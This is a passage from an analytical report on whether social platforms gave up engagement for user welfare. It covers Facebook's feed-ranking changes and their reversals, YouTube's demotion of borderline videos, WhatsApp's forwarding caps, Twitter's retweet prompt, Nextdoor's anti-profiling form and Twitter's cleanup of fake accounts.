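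Facebook was losing interest in time spent as a target. In 2015 Zuckerberg wrote in an email that he wanted to raise time spent by 12% the following year, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). In a deposition quoted in Lee's *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* (2026), he said that time spent had been a major goal, but that the company turned to other metrics "sometime during 2017". He had an interest in saying so, because New Mexico was suing Meta for failing to disclose what it knew about addiction. If he was right, Facebook had just stopped trying to maximize time spent when it gave up the 50 million hours a day.

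The January ranking also seems to have benefited Facebook. In tests from August 2018, time on Facebook was down as predicted, but comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. A research note from November 2019 credited the ranking with more daily users, more revenue and more time spent looking at the News Feed. Both accounts of time may be right, if people watched less video elsewhere on Facebook and spent longer in the feed. Either way, the ranking was mainly an investment. The video changes of late 2017 were closer to a sacrifice, because they lost Facebook some of its American and Canadian daily users as well as the 50 million hours.

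### Angrier posts

If the ranking was meant to make time on Facebook more valuable, users should have noticed, but the evidence from inside the company that they did is weak. According to one memo, people did seem to find content from close friends more meaningful and trustworthy than content from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many thought the quality of their feeds had gone down.

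In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that its formula was making BuzzFeed's most divisive content go viral while articles on self-care and animals struggled. His example was a list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a motive to blame the algorithm because he had lost traffic, but a Facebook researcher found in November that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments did get more clicks. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites.

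Political parties reported similar effects to Facebook's researchers. One Polish party estimated that the ranking had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%, and parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and they may have blamed the ranking to excuse their own behavior. But they were also admitting to something that reflected badly on them, and researchers heard such admissions in several countries.

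Outside researchers could see much less. A 2019 report described by Nieman Lab (2021) found that articles on abortion, religion and guns did well after the change, and that "angry" was the dominant reaction on many pages. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) examined posts from the public pages and groups that about 1,100 American users followed. It compared posts after January 2018 with a forecast based on earlier trends. The political share of posts was 15.5% higher than forecast in the first year and 22.1% higher by the fourth, while the number of political posts barely changed.

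Zaman and colleagues' data cover what pages and groups published, not what Facebook showed to anyone. They think Facebook had filtered out dull non-political posts, but a fall in non-political posts in these data would more naturally mean that the pages behind them posted less, perhaps because fewer people were seeing their work. The study is good evidence that what pages and groups posted changed after 2018, though Zaman and colleagues caution that elections, the pandemic and Facebook's other changes could account for some of the difference.

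Facebook replied publicly that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions". In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and that engaging with friends and family was still better for people than the alternative. This is true, but it did not address the narrower charge in the staff memos, that the formula rewarded divisive posts. Another spokeswoman told CNN that the ranking was not a "sea change", because Facebook had always counted likes and comments, and that the company had run three tests before launch.

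Zuckerberg replied more personally in October 2021. He asked whether a company that put profit first would have made a change it knew would reduce time spent, and called it "deeply illogical" to think that Facebook pushed anger for money when advertisers hate to appear beside it. He has a point about intentions, since nothing in these files suggests that anyone set out to make users angry. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the company had not understood how the change might backfire. But by 2019 Facebook's own researchers had explained the problem in some detail, and what the company did after that is better evidence of its priorities.

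### The fixes Facebook turned down

Staff proposed several ways to calm the feed while keeping the ranking. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. That July others proposed cutting the weight of several reactions to that of a like, or to zero. The company's research had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic political posts, so this seemed an easy improvement. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook dropped the plan to do it worldwide at the last minute. One employee explained that "the voice of caution won out" over treating some emotions differently.

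Demoting individual bad posts was not a reliable substitute. An average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and some reached a billion. Halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed.

In early tests, reducing the role of downstream MSI in ranking posts about civic and health topics had limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. A team led by Anna Stepanov proposed extending it to other subjects. One reason appears in *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked Facebook plan for a month-long test in countries at risk of violence. The software that identified civic posts missed many of them in those countries, so a fix that depended on it would miss them too. Removing downstream MSI for every post avoided the problem.

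After briefing Zuckerberg, Stepanov wrote to colleagues in April 2020 that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, she reported, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." So Facebook would make the feed less inflammatory only if people kept commenting and sharing about as much as before.

This is one employee's summary of a meeting, and it does not specify how large a "material" loss would be. Internal teams projected that removing the MSI model would reduce misinformation by 30% to 50%, according to Just Security's summary of a complaint that Haugen filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The complaint comes from an opponent of the company, and Just Security does not explain how staff arrived at the range.

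In 2017, Zuckerberg accepted a 5% fall in time spent and announced it to investors, but time spent was no longer the company's main goal. He set a much stricter condition when a later fix risked lowering the metric that had replaced time spent.

### What Facebook later took apart

Facebook kept adjusting the ranking for years, usually without telling the public. The table lists the dates given by Hagey and Horwitz, Metz, and Merrill and Oremus.

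| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Every reaction falls from five times the value of a like to four |
| By September 2018 | Feeds in 11 countries get a "more balanced" mix of meaningful interactions and video |
| April 2019 | Facebook starts demoting posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions |
| Spring 2020 | Downstream MSI loses its role for civic and health posts |
| 2020 | Every reaction falls to one and a half likes |
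| About October 2020 | "Angry" falls to zero, "love" and "sad" rise to two likes, and one-character comments stop counting |
| January 2021 | After the Capitol riot, Facebook caps the weight of live video at 60, when it had gone as high as 600 |
| August 2021 | Facebook expands tests that give predicted comments and shares less weight for political posts |

The fall 2020 change is the most useful test of whether calming the feed had to reduce engagement. After Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Facebook changed several other weights at about the same time, so the change to angry reactions may not explain all of these results. Still, the company had spent more than a year resisting a change that caused it no measurable loss. User welfare was not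 the only consideration, since the staff who chose a weight of zero instead of half a point had asked the communications department which would be easier to defend.

The reversal that did most to protect Facebook's growth came much sooner. In April 2018, three months after the launch, staff found that the new ranking was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. According to the 2019 note, the company could make up the loss by relying less on meaningful interactions and recommending more videos. By the end of September it was using some version of that mix in 11 countries. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for meaningful interactions "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions" and that ranking public content was a better one. Facebook was moving back toward video well before competition from TikTok led it to make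 video the center of the feed.

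## Showing less borderline, divisive and political content

Facebook's 2018 ranking moved divisive posts up the feed because people commented on them. Platforms can also demote such posts, which means ranking them lower without deleting them. YouTube began demoting conspiracy theories and fake cures in 2019 and probably lost very little engagement as a result. Facebook lost visits when it demoted posts that users thought were bad for the world, and it then demoted them less strongly. It later showed less political content too. People used Facebook somewhat less as a result, but it kept the policy until January 2025.

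### How demotion works

YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* explains one common method. Outside evaluators watch a sample of videos and judge their quality by public guidelines. Each video gets up to nine opinions, and doctors advise on medical claims. YouTube then trains a program to predict the evaluators' judgments and runs it across the site. This classifier scores how likely each video is to be harmful misinformation or "borderline", meaning close to breaking the rules. The recommendation system ranks high-scoring videos lower, so fewer people see them. The videos stay online, and anyone can find them by searching or subscribing to the channel.

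How many views a post loses depends on the strength of the demotion. Suppose a platform multiplies a post's usual ranking score by 1 − sp, where p is the classifier's estimate of the chance that the post is bad and s is the strength. A post with a score of 80 and p = 0.9 drops to about 15 if s is 0.9, but only to 44 if s is 0.5. A typical user who stops scrolling at posts that score 40 would still see the post, lower in the feed, after the weaker demotion but not after the stronger one.

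Classifiers also make mistakes. A company that demotes only the posts it is almost certain are bad will miss many bad ones, and if it lowers that threshold to catch more of them, it will also demote more harmless posts.

### YouTube's borderline videos

In January 2019, YouTube (2019) announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatant falsehoods about the September 11 attacks. The company said the change would affect less than 1% of the videos on the site and give people a better experience. The change started with a small set of videos in the United States. By March 2021, it covered every country where YouTube operated, according to a YouTube leaflet.

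YouTube reported in December 2019 that Americans were spending 70% less time watching borderline videos that it recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. The figure compares four weeks in September and October with January. YouTube presumably used its own classifier to decide which videos to count, so the figure would leave out any that the classifier missed. Popular Science's *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* notes that little public evidence supports the company's claims, although outside research has found some improvement.

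The loss of total watch time must have been small. YouTube said borderline and misleading videos made up a fraction of 1% of American viewing, a smaller share than meditation videos. If their share was also below 1% before the change, a 70% cut would have reduced total watch time by less than 0.7%, even if viewers had watched nothing else instead.

Cristos Goodrow went further in a 2021 post for YouTube, writing that the company had seen no evidence that borderline videos were more engaging than others on average. He noted that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than videos that say the earth is round. Zuckerberg had written the opposite about Facebook in 2018, in a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote. He said that people engage more with posts that come closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterward that they didn't like them. Both could be right, because low view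 counts show that few people seek out flat-earth videos but don't show how people behave after coming across one.

YouTube also had little revenue to lose. Goodrow explained that many advertisers refuse to appear beside borderline videos, so each one watched is a missed chance to sell an ad. "Responsibility is good for business," he wrote. That helps explain why the policy spread instead of being dropped, but it also makes the policy a weak test of whether a platform will give up revenue for its users' welfare.

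### Posts that were "bad for the world"

Facebook faced a harder choice in 2020, after it had asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". The posts that reached the most people were more likely than average to be called bad. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) uses internal documents and interviews with employees to describe what happened next.

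Facebook staff trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts. In early tests, people saw less objectionable material but opened Facebook less often. Staff wrote in an internal summary that the results were good except for the fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first version had, but visits and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved it.

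The invented example above suggests why the weaker version lost Facebook fewer visits. A weak demotion mainly hides posts that barely ranked high enough to be seen, and leaves the most compelling ones near the top. If those top posts brought people back, Facebook kept its visits by leaving much of the problem in place.

Retention fell as well as engagement, but Roose and colleagues do not say by how much or how long the test ran. Visits might have recovered, as they did when Facebook sent fewer notifications, but the summary suggests that the team changed course without waiting to find out. A Facebook spokesman replied that the company never changed the feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who had talked to reporters had no decision-making authority. The first point is compatible with the summary, which mentions no other objection to the stronger version.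 The outcome also fits the condition Zuckerberg had set that April, when he ruled out calming the feed if it meant a material loss of comments and shares.

Facebook may have chosen the survey question partly for appearances. Cunningham and colleagues mention claims by former employees that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Demoting posts that users dislike is easier to defend than demoting posts that the company considers false.

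Facebook also limited such changes for reasons other than engagement. It built a tool to demote "hate bait", posts that break no hate-speech rule but attract many hateful comments. Two people told Roose and colleagues that the company used it on groups but not on pages, after its policy team found that it would mostly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, disputed this. He said the tool could punish publishers unfairly for their followers' comments, and could let hostile users get a page demoted by spamming it.

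### The "nicer news feed"

In the days after the November 2020 presidential election, false claims of fraud were spreading quickly on Facebook. Zuckerberg agreed to an emergency change that gave more weight to "news ecosystem quality", a secret score Facebook assigned to publishers, which usually played a minor role in ranking. CNN, The New York Times and NPR became much more visible, and highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible.

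Employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Rosen said there had never been a plan to make the changes permanent, and Facebook reversed this one in December, according to a New York Times article cited in Accountable Tech's *Facebook Election Backsliding*. Samidh Chakrabarti, who had run Facebook's civic integrity team, later complained that the company's plans for the 2022 midterms included no temporary ranking changes.

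The emergency change may have altered less than its supporters hoped. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, cite an analysis of web browsing by 1.3 million Americans, which found that the change reduced daily visits to low-quality publishers but had little effect on their monthly traffic. The change was also a weak test of what Facebook would give up, since altering the feed for a few weeks sacrificed little, and Roose and colleagues report that the effect on time spent was unclear.

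### Less politics

After the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, Facebook looked for longer-lasting ways to calm the platform. The Wall Street Journal reported that it cancelled plans to resume recommending civic and health groups. Zuckerberg told investors later that month that people didn't want "politics and fighting to take over their experience" (Axios, *Facebook tries to end its love-hate affair with politics*, 2021). In February the company began showing less political content to a small percentage of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia.

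In August, Facebook called the results positive and announced that it would put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. In the announcement, which Nieman Lab reprinted, it also promised to give more weight to predictions that users would react badly to a post. Facebook went further than this and stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts at all, according to a January 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation quoted at length in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*. Facebook also favored posts that users considered worth their time. In a 15-day test in 2020, adding predictions of whether users would consider a post worth their time had reduced views of misinformation by 12%, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

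Techdirt says the investigation found that the change reduced use of Facebook and that the company apparently considered the loss acceptable, but it gives no figure. Of the changes in this section, this one still comes closest to an accepted loss on a large scale, because Facebook later made it permanent and applied it worldwide.

Before that, in late 2021, Zuckerberg and the board took a much harsher approach, telling staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. According to the part of the investigation that Election Law Blog reproduces, people familiar with the discussions said the leaders were tired of accusations of political bias and censorship, and that advertisers and investors had also been pressing the company over its role in politics. User welfare was at most one of several reasons.

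Facebook tried the harsher demotion in the United States and Canada. The Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs* reports that Fox News and CNN lost between 40% and 60% of their audience on the site by one measure, while views of less trusted outlets fell less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and users gave less money through Facebook's fundraising tool. The share of Americans who thought Facebook was bad for politics stayed at about 60%. An internal analysis concluded that heavy demotion had a "high and inefficient cost", and Zuckerberg ended it by late June 2022.

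An internal presentation explains much of this failure. Most users wanted at least as much civic content as they already saw, but they disliked the divisiveness and misinformation in it. Demoting the whole topic took away posts they wanted, whereas ignoring predicted comments and shares targeted the kind of post they complained about. A May 2022 update to Meta's post *Political Content in Feeds* (2021) reported that users who got the milder change said they saw less content they didn't find valuable. Meta introduced that version globally in July.

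Politics fell from 6% of feed views around the 2020 election to below 3% by early 2023, according to internal estimates quoted by Social Media Today. Talaga and colleagues measured the effect from outside the company, using reactions to more than five million posts by 40 American news organizations. Between 2021 and 2024, average reactions to a news post fell by about 78%, while reactions to posts from 21 non-news pages, such as those of Walmart and the National Football League, rose. The news organizations did not post less, so Facebook's ranking is the most likely cause.

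Talaga and colleagues found that low-quality sources lost the most reactions, whereas the internal documents show that Facebook's staff found high-quality publishers lost the most views. The harsh demotion lasted only months and their study covers years, so the milder ranking that followed the experiment may have hit low-quality sources harder.

### Free expression and the 2025 reversal

On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced in a video that Meta was relaxing its moderation, and the company stopped limiting civic content. In a written statement quoted in Masnick's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta’s New Content Moderation*, Meta said that efforts to manage content had "gone too far" and that it was making too many mistakes and censoring too much harmless material.

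The free-expression case is strongest against demoting politics as a topic. When Meta limited political content on Instagram and Threads in 2024, Fortune (2024) warned that its definitions were vague and could discourage people from discussing anything of substance. Conservatives had also objected to YouTube's policy, and NewsBusters' *YouTube Made 30 Changes to Lower ‘Borderline’ Video Views by 70 Percent* (2019) complained that a platform that called itself open was holding back videos that broke none of its rules. Facebook's own research supports part of this case, since most of its users did not want less civic content and the harsh demotion hurt established news outlets.

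Defenders of demotion reply that nobody has a right to be recommended. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* argues that showing false stories to fewer people limited "freedom of reach", a phrase from the technologist Aza Raskin, while leaving everyone free to speak. Even Elon Musk, who wanted looser rules at Twitter, promised "freedom of speech, but not freedom of reach" in 2022. Any ranked feed favors some posts over others, so restoring the reward for predicted comments would be as much an editorial choice as removing it was.

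Both sides could accept much of the milder policy, which stopped giving posts extra reach for provoking arguments but didn't reduce the reach of a whole topic. Meta dropped it along with the rest. Media Matters (2025), a campaign group opposed to the reversal, points out that the announcement came less than two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office and that Fox News reportedly received the video first. The timing suggests that politics influenced the decision more than competition for users did. The group also argues that Facebook can't have been censoring right-leaning posts because they did better than others, but those posts might have done even better without the limits.

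Reactions to news rose after the policy ended, especially for low-quality sources. But the recovery began around the November 2024 election, and Talaga and colleagues' data stop in mid-February 2025, so some of the rise may reflect unusual interest in the news.

### Five rankings on three platforms

Facebook's experience alone can't show whether a calmer feed always reduces how much people use a platform. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested this on Facebook, Reddit and X without the companies' help. They paid survey firms to recruit Americans who used these sites on a computer, and 9,386 people kept the researchers' browser extension installed for at least a week. When someone opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared. The control group's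 posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so any delay was the same for everyone.

The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and randomly assigned the other participants to one of five rankings:

- "Uprank Bridging" raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" did the same and lowered insults and moral outrage.
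- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced some political posts with ones that defied expectations of Democrats or Republicans.
- "Diverse Approval" replaced political posts with ones that a language model thought both sides would value.
- "Add News" inserted articles from credible outlets across the political spectrum.

Together, the five rankings reduced hostility between party supporters by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points. That is small, but Stray and colleagues compare it with the gap's long-term growth in the United States of about 0.6 points a year. They found no effect on well-being.

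Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms can benefit society without hurting their business. On this reading, Facebook had already tuned its feed closely to hold people's attention, and X had not.

An experiment cited by Cunningham and colleagues, run on Twitter before it became X, makes this plausible. People rated tweets that Twitter's ranking had picked for them and the latest tweets from accounts they followed. They liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than political tweets from the unranked feed. Twitter was therefore promoting political posts that its users would rather not have seen. Ranking by users' own ratings made the feed less angry, but mostly by removing tweets from the other party's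 side, so a feed that people prefer could also be more one-sided.

The extension changed all three sites at once, so another possible explanation for the gain on X is that some people found Facebook and Reddit less absorbing and spent that time on X instead. The gain on X equals a little over half of the combined loss on the other two sites. The results for Diverse Approval also fit this explanation, since it was the only ranking that did not significantly reduce time on Facebook or Reddit and the only one under which time on X fell. An experiment that changed one site at a time could separate the two explanations.

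The rankings also made people's reported experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of this decline, perhaps because they replaced posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations with no significant harm to people's experience, though it too appeared to reduce time on Facebook and Reddit.

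These estimates cover only computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Six months may also be too short to see the full effect on use. Stray and colleagues think people adjust to a new ranking in about three months, but Pandora's listeners took more than a year to react fully to extra ads. The experiment still shows that the effect on use varies with the platform and the ranking. If part of the gain on X was time diverted from the other two sites, then a company that makes its feed less divisive on its own could lose users' time to a rival that changed nothing.

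## Limits on forwarding, sharing and fake accounts

Friction is any added step or limit that makes an action, such as forwarding a message, slower or rarer. It reduces use on purpose, whereas any fall in use from ranking divisive posts lower is a side effect. A company that uses friction against rumors succeeds only if people forward less, and the loss appears in its engagement figures at once. MPR News' *Social network Nextdoor moves to block racial profiling online* (2016) called friction "a dirty word" in an industry whose engineers try to shave seconds off the time it takes to post.

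WhatsApp limited forwarding in 2018, and the limits seem to have lasted. Twitter added an extra step to retweeting in 2020 and removed it after eight weeks.

### How a cap can stop a rumor

A message keeps spreading if each person who forwards it leads, on average, to more than one new person who forwards it too:

new forwarders per forwarder = recipients per forward × share of recipients who forward

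Suppose that 90% of the people who forward a rumor send it to two others, and the remaining 10% send it to 100. The average is 11.8 recipients. If a tenth of recipients forward the rumor again, each forwarder leads to 1.18 new ones, and 1,000 forwarders become about 5,200 after ten rounds. If the app caps forwarding at five recipients, the average drops to 2.3 and each forwarder leads to only 0.23 new ones. The 1,000 forwarders then lead to 230, then 53, then 12, and the rumor soon dies out. The cap affects only one in ten forwarders, but it reduces the average number of copies each forwarder sends by about 80%.

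Real caps limit spread less, because they count chats and a chat can be a group. If each forwarder sends a rumor to one group of 50 people and 3% of them pass it on, each forwarder creates 1.5 new ones on average, so the rumor grows even under a cap of one chat. People can also forward the same message repeatedly, though MacRumors (2020) pointed out that this takes much more manual effort.

### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

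In 2018, rumors contributed to a series of mob killings in India, with roughly a dozen deaths between May and late July, according to Poynter (2018). India was WhatsApp's biggest market, with 200 million of its 1.5 billion monthly users (Fortune, 2018). On July 19, WhatsApp began testing a limit on how many chats users could forward a message to at once. The limit was 20 worldwide and 5 in India, where WhatsApp also removed a quick-forward button beside photos and videos. The old limit was over 250, according to Recode's *WhatsApp Will Drastically Limit Forwarding to Stop the Spread of Fake news* (2018).

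WhatsApp's announcement, *More changes to forwarding* (2018), said the limits would help keep WhatsApp "a private messaging app", as its designers had intended. It did not mention the killings. In January 2019, after six months of testing, the company extended the five-chat cap to everyone and said the test had "significantly reduced forwarded messages around the world".

WhatsApp introduced a stricter cap in April 2020, when hoaxes about the coronavirus were circulating, including one that blamed 5G phone networks. Once a message had been forwarded more than five times, users could forward it to only one chat at a time. WhatsApp (2020) said that forwarding had increased significantly, that users found it overwhelming, and that it could spread misinformation.

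Two figures for the effect often appear together, but they measure different things. WhatsApp wrote in an April 2020 post that all forwards worldwide had fallen 25% after the earlier limits. It later told the press that "highly forwarded" messages had fallen 70% in about two weeks after the one-chat cap, as The Next Web reported in *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits* (2020). The cap could cause a drop that large without people becoming more careful, since someone who used to send such a message to five chats and now sends it to one has cut it by 80%.

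Neither figure shows how many of the missing messages were false, and WhatsApp could not find out because it encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipients can read them. It could still count how often people had forwarded a message, but it had no ranked feed in which to demote messages. Making forwarding harder was therefore one of the few tools it had, though the limits also applied to the helpful information, jokes and prayers that the company acknowledged people forward.

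The limits still meet most of the tests for an accepted loss. WhatsApp measured a fall in one kind of engagement, said the limits were in its users' interests, applied them to everyone and then tightened them. It did not publish the effect on total messages or daily users, so there is no evidence that it gave up any retention.

The five-chat cap still appears to be in force. WhatsApp's announcement was on its website in 2026 with no notice of a reversal. Guiding Tech's undated guide, *Why Can't I Forward Messages on WhatsApp*, describes the same cap and adds that only one of the five chats can be a group if the message has already been forwarded. That rule partly limits how many people a user can reach by forwarding to groups, each of which counts as one chat. Recent evidence about the one-chat cap is scarcer, but there is no sign that WhatsApp has withdrawn it.

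### Twitter's extra step

On October 20, 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter began showing users worldwide a comment box when they tried to retweet a post. Adding a comment would turn the retweet into a "quote tweet", but users could still send an ordinary retweet by leaving the box empty. Twitter (2020) admitted that this added friction but hoped that people would think about why they were sharing a post and add their own thoughts. In the formula, Twitter was trying to lower the share of people who passed a post on, rather than the number of recipients, which WhatsApp had cut.

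In November, Twitter (2020) reported that retweets had fallen by 23% and quote tweets had risen by 26%, for a combined drop of 20%. Those figures imply that ordinary retweets had made up about 94% of sharing, so more than ten retweets disappeared for every quote tweet gained. Twitter said the prompt had slowed the spread of misleading information simply by reducing sharing overall, and it kept the prompt for the time being.

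Twitter withdrew the prompt on December 16, the same month Facebook ended its "nicer news feed". Twitter said the extra quote tweets added little, since 45% contained a single word and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. In its statement, quoted by 9to5Mac, it also listed the 20% fall in sharing among the disappointments, though a month earlier it had presented that fall as the way the prompt worked. Some users had not realized that they could still retweet normally, according to Engadget's *Retweets are back to normal as Twitter ends its quote tweet experiment*.

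Twitter had tried two other changes before the election and dropped both in November. It stopped recommending posts that other people had liked, found no significant effect on misinformation, and brought the recommendations back so that people could discover new accounts. It also stopped showing personalized trending topics in the United States unless its staff had added an explanation. User reports of bad content fell significantly, but Twitter dropped the rule because it left too few topics to show.

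*Sharing News Left and Right* (Ershov and Morales, 2024), an outside study of more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets, found another problem with the retweet prompt. Retweets fell by over 15% on average, and visits to the outlets' websites fell too. Outlets with poor records for accuracy lost no more than the others, and perhaps less. Left-leaning outlets lost about 20% of their retweets and right-leaning ones only 5%, apparently because conservative users were more likely to ignore the prompt.

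Because Twitter changed the button for everyone at once, the study had no unaffected users to compare against, and news about the election could have affected the two sides differently. To address this, Ershov and Morales looked at tweets by college football teams and found the same pattern, with sharing falling less for teams from mostly Republican counties. They conclude that the policy failed. That is fair if the aim was to slow false news more than true news, but less sharing presumably still meant that fewer false stories circulated.

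More targeted friction seems to have done better. Twitter also warned people who were about to share a post it had labeled as misleading, and credited the warning with a 29% fall in quote tweets of such posts, according to MPR News' *Twitter keeps some measures it says slowed election misinformation* (2020). Such warnings affect only a small part of all sharing, so the company loses little. But someone must first identify the misleading posts, which WhatsApp couldn't do.

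### Nextdoor's crime reports

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, also added friction where the harm occurred. In 2015, journalists reported that its members were describing people as suspicious for little more than being Black or Hispanic. Oakland's vice mayor urged city departments to stop using the service to communicate with residents until Nextdoor dealt with the problem, and local groups proposed replacing the blank text box for crime reports with a form like a police questionnaire.

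Nextdoor tested six versions of the form in 2016. The most effective one asked people whether what they had seen was still suspicious if they ignored the person's race, and required more details if they mentioned race. According to Splinter's *How Nextdoor reduced racist posts by 75%*, reviewers rated posts for racial profiling without knowing which version the writer had used, and found 75% less of it than in a control group that used the old form. Some engineers had wanted to suggest better descriptions instead of requiring them, but Nextdoor made the form compulsory in all 110,000 of its American neighborhoods (Nextdoor, 2016).

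Nextdoor did not say in its announcement how many posts were lost because of the form. BuzzFeed News' *Nextdoor Rolls Out Product Fix It Hopes Will Stem Racial Profiling* reported that the number of crime reports people abandoned before publishing had risen by 50%, and quoted Nirav Tolia, the chief executive, describing a "fairly significant dropoff". The resulting fall in published reports depends on what share of people already gave up. If that share rose from 10% to 15%, published reports would fall by about 6%; if it rose from 40% to 60%, they would fall by a third. Tolia acknowledged a "business cost" but thought quality mattered more than quantity.

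This is the best evidence in any of these cases that friction had a benefit, because the ratings were blind, though they covered only posts that went through the form. Almost nine months after the launch, BuzzFeed News found that the form had only just reached Android phones, was still missing from iPhones, and did not cover comments or urgent alerts. Profiling continued in all these places. Nextdoor kept the idea, however. Fortune (2021) reported that its next chief executive, Sarah Friar, described similar prompts that year and told a conference that the trade-off between growth and "slowing people down" had led to some of the company's toughest discussions.

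### Twitter's missing users

Removing fake accounts also lowers a usage metric, but it need not reduce use by real people. In its second-quarter letter to shareholders, Twitter (2018) reported 335 million monthly users, a million fewer than in the previous quarter, and predicted that it would lose several million more. Analysts had expected a gain of a million, according to Malaysiakini. Fortune's *Twitter Shares Plunge as Company Predicts Decline in Users* (2018) reported that the shares fell by as much as 20% in early trading.

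In the letter, Twitter said three things had together reduced monthly users by more than 3 million: its work on the platform's "health", its refusal to pay phone companies to carry tweets by text message in some countries, and, to a lesser extent, new European privacy rules. It did not say how much each contributed, so investors may not have been punishing it only for deleting bots. In May, Twitter had been challenging more than 9 million suspicious accounts a week, but many of the accounts it removed had never counted as monthly users, because it caught them when they signed up or because they had been inactive for over a month.

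Twitter also said in the letter that it had moved engineers off projects meant to attract users and onto work on privacy rules and the platform's health, and that it expected slower growth in the near term as a result. This part of the loss involved real people, though Twitter expected the change to be beneficial eventually. In early experiments, abuse reports fell by 4% in search and 8% in conversations.

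Despite the loss, Twitter's daily users were up 11% on the year before and revenue was up 24%. Executives said the clean-up had not hurt revenue. It may even have helped, because advertisers don't want to pay to reach bots.

At the end of 2018 Twitter had 321 million monthly users. In February 2019 it announced that it would soon stop reporting that number and gave investors a new one, "monetizable" daily users, which stood at 126 million and had grown 9% in a year. The switch drew attention away from the monthly decline, as AdExchanger remarked, but Twitter had a reasonable case for it. In the 2018 letter it had already called daily use the best measure of its success, and the new figure was closer to what advertisers paid for. The change also made future clean-ups easier, because deleting an account that never saw an ad would no longer lower the number investors watched.

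### Why some limits lasted

WhatsApp's ownership and business model probably made its limits easier to keep. Facebook did not give investors a quarterly count of WhatsApp forwards, and the app carried no ads at the time, so fewer forwards did not reduce its ad revenue. Twitter was a separate listed company that earned about 85% of its revenue from ads in the second quarter of 2018. Retweets also helped fill its users' feeds, so a 20% drop in sharing left them with less to read between the ads. Twitter never said whether the prompt reduced revenue. Reliance on ads can't fully explain these decisions, because Twitter had accepted a public fall in monthly users two years earlier and Nextdoor kept its form despite the business cost.

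People use WhatsApp because their families and friends do, so a cap on forwarding gives them little reason to move a family chat to another app. Twitter's users often come for news and strangers' opinions, which they can find elsewhere. This may have made Twitter more nervous about the prompt, but the company did not report losing any users over it.

Political pressure also lasted longer for some companies than for others. The Indian government had demanded that WhatsApp act, and rumors could lead to more killings at any time. Oakland's officials were also a lasting concern for Nextdoor, which promoted its partnerships with cities and police. American pressure on platforms focused on elections, and Twitter had said from the start that it would reconsider its changes after the vote.

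Each company's goal probably mattered more than any of this. WhatsApp said it wanted less forwarding, so a 25% fall counted as success. Twitter wanted more thoughtful sharing, so when users added one-word comments, it could call the prompt a failure even though the prompt had slowed the spread of posts. Encryption also protected WhatsApp from the kind of scrutiny Twitter faced. Ershov and Morales could sort public tweets by outlet and show that Twitter's prompt did not single out unreliable news. WhatsApp's limits may have been just as poorly targeted, but nobody could easily run the same test on private messages.

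## Instagram's hidden like counts and its ban on cosmetic-surgery filters

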